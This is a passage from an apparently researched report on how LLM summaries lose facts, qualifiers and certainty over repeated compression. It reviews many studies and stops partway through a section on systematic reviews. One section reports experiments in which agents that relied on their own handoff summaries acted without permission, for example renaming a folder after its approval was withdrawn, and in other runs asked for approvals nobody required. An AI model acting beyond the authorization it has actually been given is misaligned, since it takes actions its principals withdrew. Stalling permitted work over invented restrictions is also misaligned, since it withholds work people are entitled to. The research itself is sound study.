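Hierarchical merging avoids very long inputs, but facts in the middle of each merge's input can still be lost. In the 1,000-document example, the summary of document 5 is in the middle of the first merge, and the position of its contents in later merges depends on how the files are numbered. A company could look for these losses by shuffling the documents, running the process again and comparing the two overviews.

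### Facts stated only once

Summary of a Haystack plants each of its statements in at least five documents. In real collections, many of the most important facts appear in only one document, such as a serious side effect in one trial or a missing security check in one module.

A fact that appears in several documents is more likely to reach the overview, even if the model doesn't treat repetition as a sign of importance. Suppose a fact has a 70 percent chance of surviving each step and appears in five documents whose contents are first combined in the last merge, after three earlier steps. The chance that at least one copy reaches the last merge is 1 − (1 − 0.7³)⁵, or 88 percent, and the chance that the fact also survives that merge is 61 percent. A fact from one document has a 24 percent chance of reaching the overview. The gap is wider if the model does treat repetition as a sign of importance.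 When two facts that each appear once matter only in combination, the chance is even lower, because both have to survive.

The lawsuits in Dou and colleagues' study contain many facts of this type. The parties' names recur throughout the documents, while settlement terms usually appear only near the end. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 on the filing date, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on the three items about settlements. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so the exact values are unreliable. Still, all of the top five models did badly on settlements, as well as on related cases and the monitoring of court orders, which are similarly rare. These items also tend to come late and have several parts, so it is unclear how much rarity itself lowers the scores.

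Models sometimes keep unusual information in their summaries. Only 26 percent of the trial abstracts in Trienes and colleagues' collection reported adverse effects, but the models included these effects fairly consistently when they were reported. The abstracts averaged 290 words and the summaries were up to 200 words long, so keeping a side effect was much easier than when summarizing several hundred thousand words of lawsuit documents.

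### Naming what must be kept

Vaguely telling a model what to keep achieves little. Elaraby and Litman asked four models to focus on the key arguments and tested each on both collections. Coverage rose in two of the eight comparisons, at best from 0.68 to 0.70, and fell in the other six. Liu and colleagues tried more specific prompts, step-by-step reasoning and self-correction, but the human summaries still scored higher on informativeness.

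Models can leave out details even when the prompt lists what to include. The prompt in the lawsuit study defined all 26 items, including the settlement items, and the best model still left out almost half of the details. The timing of the instructions may also matter. When Laban and Hayashi revealed a task's requirements over several turns instead of all at once, average performance fell from 90 to 65 percent, although only one of their six tasks was summarization.

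Asking about one item at a time while the model worked through the text in pieces did help. Dou and colleagues divided each case into chunks of 16,000 tokens and updated a list of findings after every chunk, with a separate query for each item. This recovered about 75 percent of the experts' details, 28 percentage points more than the summaries of the top five models contained. On settlements, the gain was 37 points. Including the question at every step also helped in the 2021 book experiment.

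Working chunk by chunk also produced many wrong or unnecessary entries. Once the model had listed an incorrect value, it tended to keep it through the later chunks. On a score that penalizes both missing and unnecessary entries, the best chunk-by-chunk run reached 39 out of 100, while GPT-4.1 reached 47 with the whole case in one prompt. The lists also had no length limit, unlike a summary, so part of the gain came from the extra room.

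The overview's length limits how many facts any instruction can preserve in it. If the company tells the model to keep every known defect, and each of the 1,000 documents reports one, even an overview containing nothing else would have room for at most a fifth of them, so the defects would need a separate list. The instruction also works only for types of fact that someone thought to name.

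## How false statements enter and spread

Overviews can also contain hallucinations, which may start as small mistakes. Suppose one module's documentation contains the sentence "The billing service relies on the login service to check permissions." This table shows the sentence at each of the four compression steps in the 1,000-document example.

| Step | Text the model writes |
|---|---|
| Summary of the document | The billing service checks permissions. |
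| First merge | The login and billing services both check permissions. |
| Second merge | Two services check permissions independently. |
| Third merge | Two services check permissions independently, so a fault in one does not expose customer data. |

The clearest mistake comes in the first step, when the model drops the words about relying on the login service. At the first merge, the model joins the resulting false statement to a true one from another summary, which says that the login service checks permissions. The later steps shorten the result and draw a natural conclusion from it, so the overview describes a second safeguard that doesn't exist.

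The merging calls can't correct a false statement by checking the original sentence, because that sentence appears only in the first prompt. A person who checks a merge against its input, as the labelers did in the 2021 book experiment, would approve the first merge. The model may detect a problem if another summary in the same merge kept a fact that contradicts the statement.

Compression removes false statements along with true ones, so it makes the remaining text more accurate only if the model is more likely to drop the false ones. Each step can also add new errors. If 2 percent of the correct statements turn false at each step, about 8 percent of them are false after four steps. General statements are even riskier. A sentence about ten modules may depend on ten statements, and if each has an independent 5 percent chance of being false, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of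 them is.

### FABLES, the 2024 baseline

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) measured how often merged summaries of whole books are wrong. To avoid paying people to read long books, they hired 14 annotators who had already read recent novels for pleasure. Five models summarized 26 of these novels by hierarchical merging. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the annotators checked each claim against the book. The table gives the percentage of claims in each category.

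| Model | Tokens per chunk | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 2.7 |

Annotators marked down at least one claim in 125 of the 130 summaries. The books averaged 121,000 tokens, so Claude 3 Opus could process most of them in one chunk, and needing little merging may have helped it. But GPT-4 Turbo also had very large chunks, and it did no better than GPT-4, which had to merge dozens of small ones. Each row of the table is a different model, so we can't tell from it how many errors came from merging.

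Most of the unfaithful claims were about events or the state of a character or relationship. In one summary, a mother discovers that someone has sold her daughter's manuscript and confronts the thief, but the confrontation never happens in the book. A reader would expect such a scene in this kind of story, so nothing in the summary looks wrong. A model that summarizes software could similarly fill a gap with something most modules do.

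For two books, Claude 3 Opus refused to merge the summaries because material from the opening and closing pages, such as notes about the author, had made them inconsistent. A model merging summaries can therefore sometimes detect a problem without access to the source, at least when the summaries conflict with each other.

Checking claims this way cost $5,200, and LLM judges were a poor substitute. The best one, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its prompt, had an F1 score of 0.58 out of 1 for identifying unfaithful claims. F1 penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Most of the studies below rely on automatic scores, so small differences between those scores are not very reliable.

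### Mistakes that need more than one document

A model that summarizes several documents can credit one document's fact to another, or present a point from a single document as a common theme. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested five models on sets of 2 to 10 news articles or conversations from the Summary of a Haystack collections. They reported that up to 75 percent of the content was hallucinated. This figure overstates how much the models made up, because it includes any point that did not match a planted statement on the requested subtopic, even if the point was true.

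The researchers then read more than 700 of the points themselves, all from summaries of two documents. Most of the errors were off-topic, repetitive or too generic to be useful. In the news summaries, fabrications accounted for 0 to 9 percent of each model's errors. Distorted details were more common, at 9 to 36 percent, and included cases where a model presented one person's opinion as a general claim.

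The models had more trouble when they had to report only points that the documents had in common. In the news summaries for this version of the task, 59 to 67 percent of all errors were points that the documents did not share. Overviews often include claims about what "most modules" do or what the trials "consistently" found, and a reader can't check such a claim by opening a single document.

The models also wrote about subjects that the documents did not cover. Belem and colleagues asked for summaries of subtopics that were related to the documents but absent from them, and told the models to answer "No insights found" if there was nothing to report. GPT-4o still wrote a summary in up to 44 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo in up to 79 percent, and models generally did worse with more documents. Llama 3.1 70B did best, declining in 71 percent of the news cases. Similarly, if a company's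 template has a fixed heading for security risks, the model may fill that section even when the documents contain nothing about security.

The study did not separately count facts credited to the wrong document, but Kim and colleagues saw a similar confusion in book summaries. Every model except Claude 3 Opus mixed up characters with people named in the closing pages. The same confusion seems likely with component documents, because they also mention people and systems that are not their subject, such as contacts and neighboring modules.

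### Errors by position

Models tend to leave out more from the middle of a long input, and they are often less accurate about what they do include from it. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by matching each summary sentence to the document that best supported it, then comparing how well the sentences about each document were supported. In four of the six collections, sentences about the first and last documents were generally better supported than those about the documents between them.

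The order of documents made the largest difference on the Summary of a Haystack collection. GPT-4o's faithfulness score was 84.6 out of 100 when the most important documents were at the end of the prompt, 66.5 when they were in the middle and 62.7 when they were at the beginning.

With GPT-4o, hierarchical merging and incremental updating both produced less faithful summaries than one plain prompt on all five collections where Wan and colleagues tried them, even though both methods give the model less text at a time. During incremental updating, the model tended either to keep its existing summary, which stayed accurate about the first document, or to concentrate on the last document. Telling the model to focus on a particular part of the input worked moderately well.

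This result adds to the evidence against splitting documents that already fit in one prompt. The five collections had only five or ten documents per summary and averaged under 8,000 words, so merging added steps without solving a length problem. The scores also came from MiniCheck, a model that judges whether a text supports a sentence. Its balanced accuracy against human judgments on long documents was 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

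Position within the summary also matters, and the last part is often the least faithful to the source. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four small models write long summaries, up to 30 percent of the length of the source. They split each summary into five equal parts and scored how well the source supported the facts in each. For Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia texts of 8,000 tokens, the scores from first part to last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. Mistral 7B was an exception and often did worst at the beginning.

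Human-written news summaries dipped in the middle but recovered at the end, so the decline isn't simply a feature of how people structure summaries. The researchers suspect that as a model writes, it relies more on its own earlier sentences and less on the source. Their measurements of attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token, fit this explanation for Llama and Mistral but show only a correlation. Belem and colleagues also found more errors in later bullets. They tried four simple fixes, and the most effective, keeping only the first five bullets, raised scores by at most 2.5 points. Cutting the end off an overview is less practical because readers often look for the conclusions there.

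Summarizing chunks and then merging the summaries helped Llama on 7,000-token texts. Without merging, the last part of its summaries scored 10.3 points lower than the average of the other four parts. With merging, the difference fell to 2.0 points, and the average across all five parts rose from 0.72 to 0.77.

The two studies may disagree because their summaries differed in length. Yang and colleagues asked for 1,400 to 1,750 words from these texts, so the final merge had little to condense. Wan and colleagues worked with summaries that averaged about 180 to 450 words. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different models. A 2,000-word overview of 1,000 documents is long but still requires heavy condensing at every step, and neither study tested that combination.

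### Showing the model the source again

If merging calls can't correct errors because they lack the source, one remedy is to include some of the source in each merge. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) tested this on 151 sets of US federal court documents and 194 books published after 2022. The court documents averaged about 156,000 tokens and the books about 133,000, and experts had written a summary of each. Ou and Lapata used two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to write summaries from chunks of 8,000 tokens.

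The researchers chose source passages in three ways. For extraction, a separate program trained to recognize key sentences selected up to 20. For retrieval, a search program used each chunk's summary as a query and returned the passages that matched it best, each about 100 tokens long. For citation, the model cited numbered passages as it wrote, and the researchers kept the ones it cited most often.

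They also used the passages in two ways. In the "replace" versions, the model merged the passages instead of the summaries. In the "support" versions, it received both and used the passages as evidence while refining and combining the summaries. There were three baselines: a single pass, with the text cut to fit the context window if necessary; plain hierarchical merging; and merging with citations but no added passages.

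The table shows two scores out of 100 for the larger model. AlignScore measures how well the source supports the model's summary. PRISMA breaks the model's summary and the expert's summary into single facts and measures how well they match in both directions, so it also penalizes omissions.

| Method | Court documents: AlignScore | Court documents: PRISMA | Books: AlignScore | Books: PRISMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
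| Single pass | 77.6 | 41.5 | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| Plain merging | 76.3 | 48.2 | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Merging with citations | 82.7 | 47.3 | 59.2 | 38.8 |
| Extraction, replace | 79.9 | 42.7 | 59.7 | 23.5 |
| Retrieval, replace | 80.3 | 43.8 | 66.7 | 25.4 |
| Citation, replace | 85.8 | 40.6 | 78.4 | 21.8 |
| Extraction, support | 79.0 | 49.7 | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Retrieval, support | 78.8 | 49.8 | 59.3 | 44.3 |
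| Citation, support | 83.9 | 46.8 | 57.0 | 40.8 |

Replacing the intermediate summaries with source passages raised AlignScore but made the final summaries much less useful. The largest AlignScore increase on books, from 57.8 to 78.4, came with a fall in PRISMA from 42.2 to 21.8. The source supported more of the content, but the model often wrote about casual dialogue and scenery instead of the main events. Passages take more words than a summary to describe an event, so fewer events fit into each merge. When Ou and Lapata let the smaller model merge retrieved passages up to 32,000 tokens at a time, its PRISMA score on books rose from 23.3 to 27.9, still below the 38.4 it scored when it kept the summaries and used retrieved passages as support.

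Extraction with support was the best method overall, raising PRISMA scores over plain merging by 1.5 points on court documents and 3.4 on books. The smaller model gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. These gains were modest and required longer prompts. Support from citations scored slightly below plain merging in both collections, apparently because the models had trouble citing the right passages.

In one check, the researchers compared the summaries' claims directly with the novel *Things We Hide from the Light*. With extraction and support, 72.7 percent of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1 percent for plain merging and 48.8 percent for extraction with replacement. AlignScore had favored replacement over plain merging across the book collection, so it may be misleading here. But the percentages are consistent with only 22 claims in each of the first two summaries. If so, extraction with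 support produced just three more correct claims than plain merging, in a single book.

In the billing example, support would correct the mistake only if the program selected the original sentence and kept it in later rounds, because each merge chooses its evidence from passages that the previous one kept. By the last merge, the evidence is only about as long as the summaries, so most of the source is missing again.

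### Rewriting and editing over many rounds

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studied how a text changes when models process it repeatedly and are supposed to keep everything. Small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translated short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one original text, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds through Thai, the car was only damaged and was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten rounds, a bus had received a $50,000 fine, and after 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation.

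Most of the story was still correct after two rounds, which consist of four model calls, as many as there are compression steps in the 1,000-document example. Thai was also the hardest of the six languages tested, and French, German and Dutch caused much less distortion. The later rounds are more relevant to incremental updating, which involves hundreds of rewrites.

The same models also lost facts steadily without translation, when they rephrased 30 news articles in English with instructions to preserve the full meaning. Stricter translation prompts reduced the distortion, as did a lower temperature, the setting that controls randomness in word choice. At a temperature near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds of translation through French and then stabilized. An incremental summary would probably be less stable, because each call adds new material.

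More recent models still introduce errors when they work on a document repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into files by category and then merging the files again. After ten pairs, or 20 edits, a perfect model would have restored the original document. The table shows how much of the content survived, on a scale from 0 to 100.

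| Model | After 2 edits | After 4 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 93.5 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 90.1 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 29.6 | 14.7 |

About 80 percent of the total loss came from a few pairs of edits that each lowered the score by at least 10 points, while other pairs left the document almost intact. If merging errors are similarly rare and severe, spot checks could easily miss them. For example, if 2 percent of the 1,111 calls in the 1,000-document example contained a serious error, a reviewer who checked 20 calls at random would have about a two-thirds chance of finding none.

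Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the best ones mainly altered it. An incorrect figure in a complete-looking table is harder to notice than a missing row. An overview depends on splitting, merging and categorizing content, and these operations were harder than local changes to the text, at least for GPT-5.2, the model in that part of the analysis. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000.

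The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 shows rapid progress, since the versions tested were only 16 months apart, according to Laban and colleagues. Some of this progress has probably carried over to summarization, so the error rates in FABLES, from models of early 2024, are likely too high for the best models of 2026. But the editing scores don't show by how much, because a summarizer can leave out material it can't handle, while an editor must preserve all of it. A lost point in the editing test can also come from a deletion or a formatting failure instead of a false statement.

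## How qualifications disappear

A model can delete a qualifier and still have a complete sentence, because conditions and hedges are usually grammatically optional. The shorter sentence can also seem more useful because it gives the reader a direct answer.

Suppose a test report on a backup server contains the sentence in the first row of this table.

| Stage | Sentence | What the model dropped |
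|---|---|---|
| Test report | In tests with up to 500 users, the backup server took over within 30 seconds in 18 of 20 trials, which suggests that it can protect the payment system once technicians replace the old network switch. | |
| First compression step | In tests with up to 500 users, the backup server usually took over within 30 seconds, which suggests that it can protect the payment system. | The old switch, and the number of failures |
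| Second compression step | The backup server usually takes over within 30 seconds, which suggests that it can protect the payment system. | The limit of 500 users |
| Third compression step | The backup server protects the payment system. | "Usually," "suggests" and the 30 seconds |

Someone who reads only the last version will think payments are safe today. A check for missing facts might not reveal the problem, since the overview does mention the backup server and what it is for.

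Merging explanations adds another reason to drop conditions. If the backups for ten services each passed a test with a different number of users, a sentence about all ten has to either list ten limits or leave them out, and a sentence without them, such as "All ten services have working backups", is much shorter.

### Conclusions broader than the research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often models broaden a study's conclusions. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of research abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity, used the present tense, or recommended an action.

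In one trial, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the dose, the 26-week duration and the comparison with a placebo.

The next table gives the percentage of 100 medical abstracts, and of their summaries, that have a broad conclusion. For the last column, the prompt also included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

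| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The often-quoted overgeneralization rates of 26 to 73 percent are for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, after subtracting the 20 percent of abstracts that already had broad conclusions. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they had broad conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee tested some models both with and without a request for accuracy, and across these models the request raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracy in the prompt may have made inaccuracy more likely, but they did not test this.

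Experts had already summarized 100 of the full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. If 25 percent of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, this odds ratio would mean that about 62 percent of the models' summaries did.

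A summary counts as overgeneralized even if it only changes "was associated" to "is associated," which many readers would hardly notice. For the four older models, the number of overgeneralized summaries equaled the number that had switched from past to present tense, so the rates may mostly reflect tense. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. The dulaglutide summary shows that serious losses occur, but the percentages don't show how common such losses are.

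Unqualified claims may also mean different things to different readers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people short research conclusions in several wordings. Laypeople rated unqualified claims, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave even higher ratings than the laypeople. This suggests that a model merging earlier summaries might treat an unqualified claim as broader than its author meant, although rating claims in a survey differs from summarizing them.

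### Changes in certainty

Hedges such as "may" and "suggests" make a claim less certain. *Aligning Uncertainty* (Kolagar and Zarcone, 2024) was an early attempt to measure whether summaries keep them. GPT-4 summarized 150 articles, cutting each from about 650 words to about 150. It also labeled expressions of uncertainty in the articles and summaries by type, such as possibility, belief or condition. A program then matched each labeled part of a summary to the most similar passage in the article.

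About 67 percent of the qualifying expressions in the summaries matched the type in the corresponding passage, and the summaries kept about 49 percent of the qualifying expressions in those passages. Conditions, such as "if it rains," had the lowest rates, at 34 and 33 percent, but the articles contained only 49 of them. GPT-4's labels were also unreliable. Linguists who checked two articles at the end found the labels about 80 percent accurate.

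The figure of 49 percent does not seem low given how short the summaries were. They were less than a quarter as long as the articles but had 44 percent as many expressions of uncertainty, so they expressed uncertainty more often per word. The mismatches are more worrying than the count, because a summary can contain plenty of hedges and still attach them to the wrong claims.

Two years later, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, compared the certainty of individual claims before and after a model rewrote them, using 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports. One radiology report listed lung disease among the possible explanations for extra space behind the breastbone, but a model's paraphrase gave it as the explanation. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the lung disease too early.

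Five models changed the certainty of 38 to 64 percent of scientific findings when asked only to paraphrase them, and 44 to 75 percent when asked to rewrite them as news. Journalists' versions of the same findings differed in certainty 24 percent of the time, although the journalists wrote under different conditions. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models did better in some cases. On news rewrites, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 percent of findings, compared with 75 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did about as badly as its smallest version.

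Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which of two texts sounded more certain. Human raters often disagreed about this, with agreement of only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model's judgments correlated better with the raters' average than a typical rater's did (0.47 against 0.34), so it is a reasonable substitute for one human rater. Many of the changes it found are probably small.

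Belem and colleagues also had each model rewrite its own output five times. Scientific findings gained nearly all of their added certainty in the first rewrite, but radiology sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of the radiology sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40 percent after five. These sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific findings, which gave the models more to remove. Audit findings and incident reports may also be heavily hedged.

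The rates were lower for whole documents. Models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims the judge could match in research abstracts, and 2 to 5 percent of the sentences in radiology reports. In the abstracts, models increased certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. The researchers had not checked this version of the test against human ratings, so they call the results initial evidence.

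*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summarizing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges and make formal ones more prominent. If the same is true of interviews, a witness's "I think it was the second alarm" may lose its hedge more easily than an engineer's "the data suggest."

It is unclear why models lean toward certainty. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they already rate as true, and found no meaningful correlation. Models may be imitating the confident style of science journalism, or training on human ratings may reward answers that sound decisive.

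### Summaries that change a decision

A lost qualifier matters most when it changes what the reader does. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 sections of quarterly company filings in which managers discuss their results, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. A model compressed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4 percent of its length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then estimated the probabilities of a bearish, neutral or bullish outcome for the company's shares over the next quarter, once from the summary and once from the full text. Each estimate was the average of three runs.

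The decision-flip rate is the share of documents for which the most likely outcome changes when the model receives the summary instead of the source. Total variation distance measures how far the probabilities move, whether or not the top outcome changes:

distance = ½ × (|change in bearish| + |change in neutral| + |change in bullish|)

Suppose the full filing leads to 20 percent bearish, 50 percent neutral and 30 percent bullish. If a summary leads to 10, 40 and 50 percent, the changes are 10, 10 and 20 points. Half their sum is 20 points, so the distance is 0.2. The decision changes from neutral to bullish. A summary that leads to 0, 60 and 40 percent also has a distance of 0.2, but the decision stays neutral.

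Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Lee and colleagues also had them reread the full text. Rereading flipped 7.0 percent of decisions on filings, while summaries from a plain prompt flipped 31.5 percent and raised the average distance from 0.050 to 0.153. The table shows the flip rates for several methods.

| What the decision model received | Filings | Investor calls |
|---|---|---|
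| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Summary from a plain prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summaries of separate chunks, joined together | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Plain summaries by two models, merged by a model | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Summary from a prompt asking for context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, chosen by an audit | 19.5% | 19.9% |

To find out what the summaries had left out, the researchers had a model split the filings into single facts and sort them into three kinds. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in sales. Context facts affect how to read a headline, such as a warning that the rise came from a one-time order. The rest is boilerplate. Context made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but only 9 percent of those in the plain summaries. Investor calls are shorter, and their summaries kept most of the context.

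Lee and colleagues then added some of the omitted facts to the summaries that had flipped a decision. In the filing summaries, adding context facts restored the original decision in 37 percent of cases, compared with 16 to 19 percent for the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. Missing context therefore seems to cause some of the flips, but almost two thirds remained after the researchers put it back. The gap was smaller for investor calls, with 33 percent restored by context and 19 to 27 percent by the other facts.

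The audit starts with two summaries by different models, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. An agent looks for points where they disagree and searches the source at least four times for the relevant passages. It then picks the summary that overstates less or, if they tie, the one that covers more of the passages it found. In a Lockheed Martin call, for example, managers said they could not yet put a figure on the Golden Dome missile-defense opportunity. One summary listed it as a main source of growth. The agent chose the other, which kept the uncertainty and a warning about older programs. The agent can't edit either summary, because in early trials its edits tended to damage the context.

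Most of the improvement came from the prompt that asked for context. The audit improved further on that prompt's result for filings, from 21.2 to 19.5 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The decision-makers in this experiment were models, and human analysts might notice a missing caveat or fill it in from experience. The decision based on the full text may also be wrong, so some flips could be improvements. Lee and colleagues tested summaries against real share prices in a commercial forecasting product. Compared with the full documents, plain summaries weakened the correlation between predicted and actual returns, while audited summaries strengthened it by 8.3 percent. The paper reports only relative changes, so the practical importance is hard to judge.

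### Permissions in handoff summaries

AI agents also write summaries for themselves. When an agent's context window fills up during a long task, the model writes a handoff summary, the program deletes most of the history, and the agent continues from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) looked for false statements about the agent's permissions in these summaries. The agents did synthetic office and coding tasks, and each task had a record of what the agent was allowed to do.

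At step 1 of one task, a colleague approved renaming a folder, and at step 3 he withdrew the approval. The summary mentioned his approval, with a condition about a maintenance window, but left out the withdrawal. In two of four runs from that summary, the agent renamed the folder. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler, the agent did not rename the folder in any run.

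Such statements were rare. In the one set of new tasks where AI readers checked every summary that a simple program had flagged as suspicious, they confirmed a false permission in 0.1 percent of the summaries by Qwen3-8B and 1.3 percent of those by gpt-oss-20b, two small open models. False restrictions appeared in 1.2 and 2.4 percent, respectively. If the readers were right, these are minimum figures, because they did not check the unflagged summaries. But at a rate of 1 percent, the 1,111 calls in the 1,000-document example would produce about 11 such errors.

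Most of the false restrictions in the new tasks arose when a summary left out exactly what had been rejected. The system had refused the agent's request to publish to the wrong place, and the summary then described publishing in general as needing approval. Other false restrictions had no basis in the record, so they were hallucinations rather than lost qualifiers.

Replacing a false statement with filler worked better for permissions than for restrictions. Across two sets of runs, agents acted without permission in 24 of 120 runs with the original summaries and in 7 with the filler, though Chu decided to combine the sets after seeing the results. In a later set, the number fell only from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. For restrictions, the main planned test found no significant effect. Agents asked for unnecessary or misdirected confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119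 with the filler, which did not give them the name of the permitted target they needed. When the summary contained the correct permission instead, they asked in only 43.

### Asking the model to keep the caveats

The SPD-RAG system already prompts the model to keep caveats at every merge, which is the obvious fix if caveats disappear because of bad prompts.

Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt backfired, but that is only weak evidence against this reply, because the prompt did not mention caveats, conditions or scope. More specific prompts did better. Lee and colleagues asked for the comparisons, caveats and risks that affect an investor's judgment. On filings, this removed about 40 percent of the flips in excess of the rereading rate. Their prompt also named the decision the reader had to make, which someone requesting a general overview of a system often can't do.

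Chu got a larger improvement by replacing one sentence in the agents' general instructions, "Some actions need approval", with one saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need it. The share of summaries with false restrictions fell from 5.0 to 1.8 percent in one set of tasks and from 1.8 to 0.3 percent in another, and agents still asked for needed approvals about as often. The new sentence was true in every task, but in a company with unwritten rules it could stop agents from asking when they should.

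In the most direct test of the reply, Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and leave the certainty unchanged. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the models no longer made findings sound more certain on average. But they still altered 40 percent of findings in paraphrases, down from 51 percent, and 42 percent in news, down from 64 percent.

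Lowering the temperature does not reliably preserve qualifications. In tests by Peters and Chin-Yee, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at temperature zero. But at the same setting, Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty in all five models, mostly increases.

A good prompt can therefore prevent many of these losses, and including one takes almost no extra work. But these experiments mostly measured a single summary or rewrite. Even if a prompt preserved 90 percent of the conditions at each of the four compression steps in the 1,000-document example, about a third of them would be lost by the end.

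Conditions also take up space. The full sentence about the backup server has 36 words and the last version has 7, so a 2,000-word overview has room for about 55 findings at the first length or 285 at the second. If the overview can't get longer, a model that follows the instruction perfectly will have to leave out more findings.

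## Finding, selecting and extracting studies for a systematic review

A systematic review finds, selects and appraises all research on a question using a method fixed in advance. It is probably the most developed procedure for turning many separate reports into one account. The team first writes a protocol that sets out the question and the rules for including studies. It then searches databases, screens the results, extracts data from the studies it keeps, and judges how trustworthy each one is. Many teams finish with a meta-analysis, which pools the results statistically.

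A systematic review team excludes whole documents under written rules, then collects the same items from every study that remains. The team records each decision so that other people can count the errors at each step. In hierarchical merging, by contrast, a model takes a little from each document and selects what to keep as it merges.

Systematic reviews are slow and expensive. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) cites one team in which two people took 189 days to screen 14,923 abstracts, and an estimate that a review can cost up to $141,194.

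### Searching

A model that helps with the search receives the research question and returns either a database query or a list of papers. Evaluators can score it by the share of known relevant studies it finds. If the search misses a study, the later steps will usually miss it too, because they start from the search results.

Some AI tools search for studies and then write a finished report. According to slides from the EPPI Centre, a research group at University College London, these tools search an incomplete body of evidence, don't appraise the studies, and summarize individual studies alongside systematic reviews. A trial could then count twice, once on its own and once through a review that includes it.

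Most of the evaluations below start with records that people had already retrieved, so their scores don't reflect what the search missed.

### Screening

Reviewers usually screen titles and abstracts first, then the full texts of the studies that pass. Godhwani and Benrimoh's program, OLIVER, gives a language model one title and abstract, the review's criteria, and a checklist for applying the criteria in a fixed order. The model returns "include" or "exclude" and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

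Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant studies the screener keeps. Specificity is the share of irrelevant studies it rejects. Cao and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. They tested otto-SR, their system for automating parts of a review, and graduate-level researchers on 32,357 citations from five reviews. The table applies the resulting percentages to an imaginary search that returns 100 relevant records and 9,900 irrelevant ones.

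| Screener | Sensitivity | Specificity | Relevant records kept | Relevant records lost | Irrelevant records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
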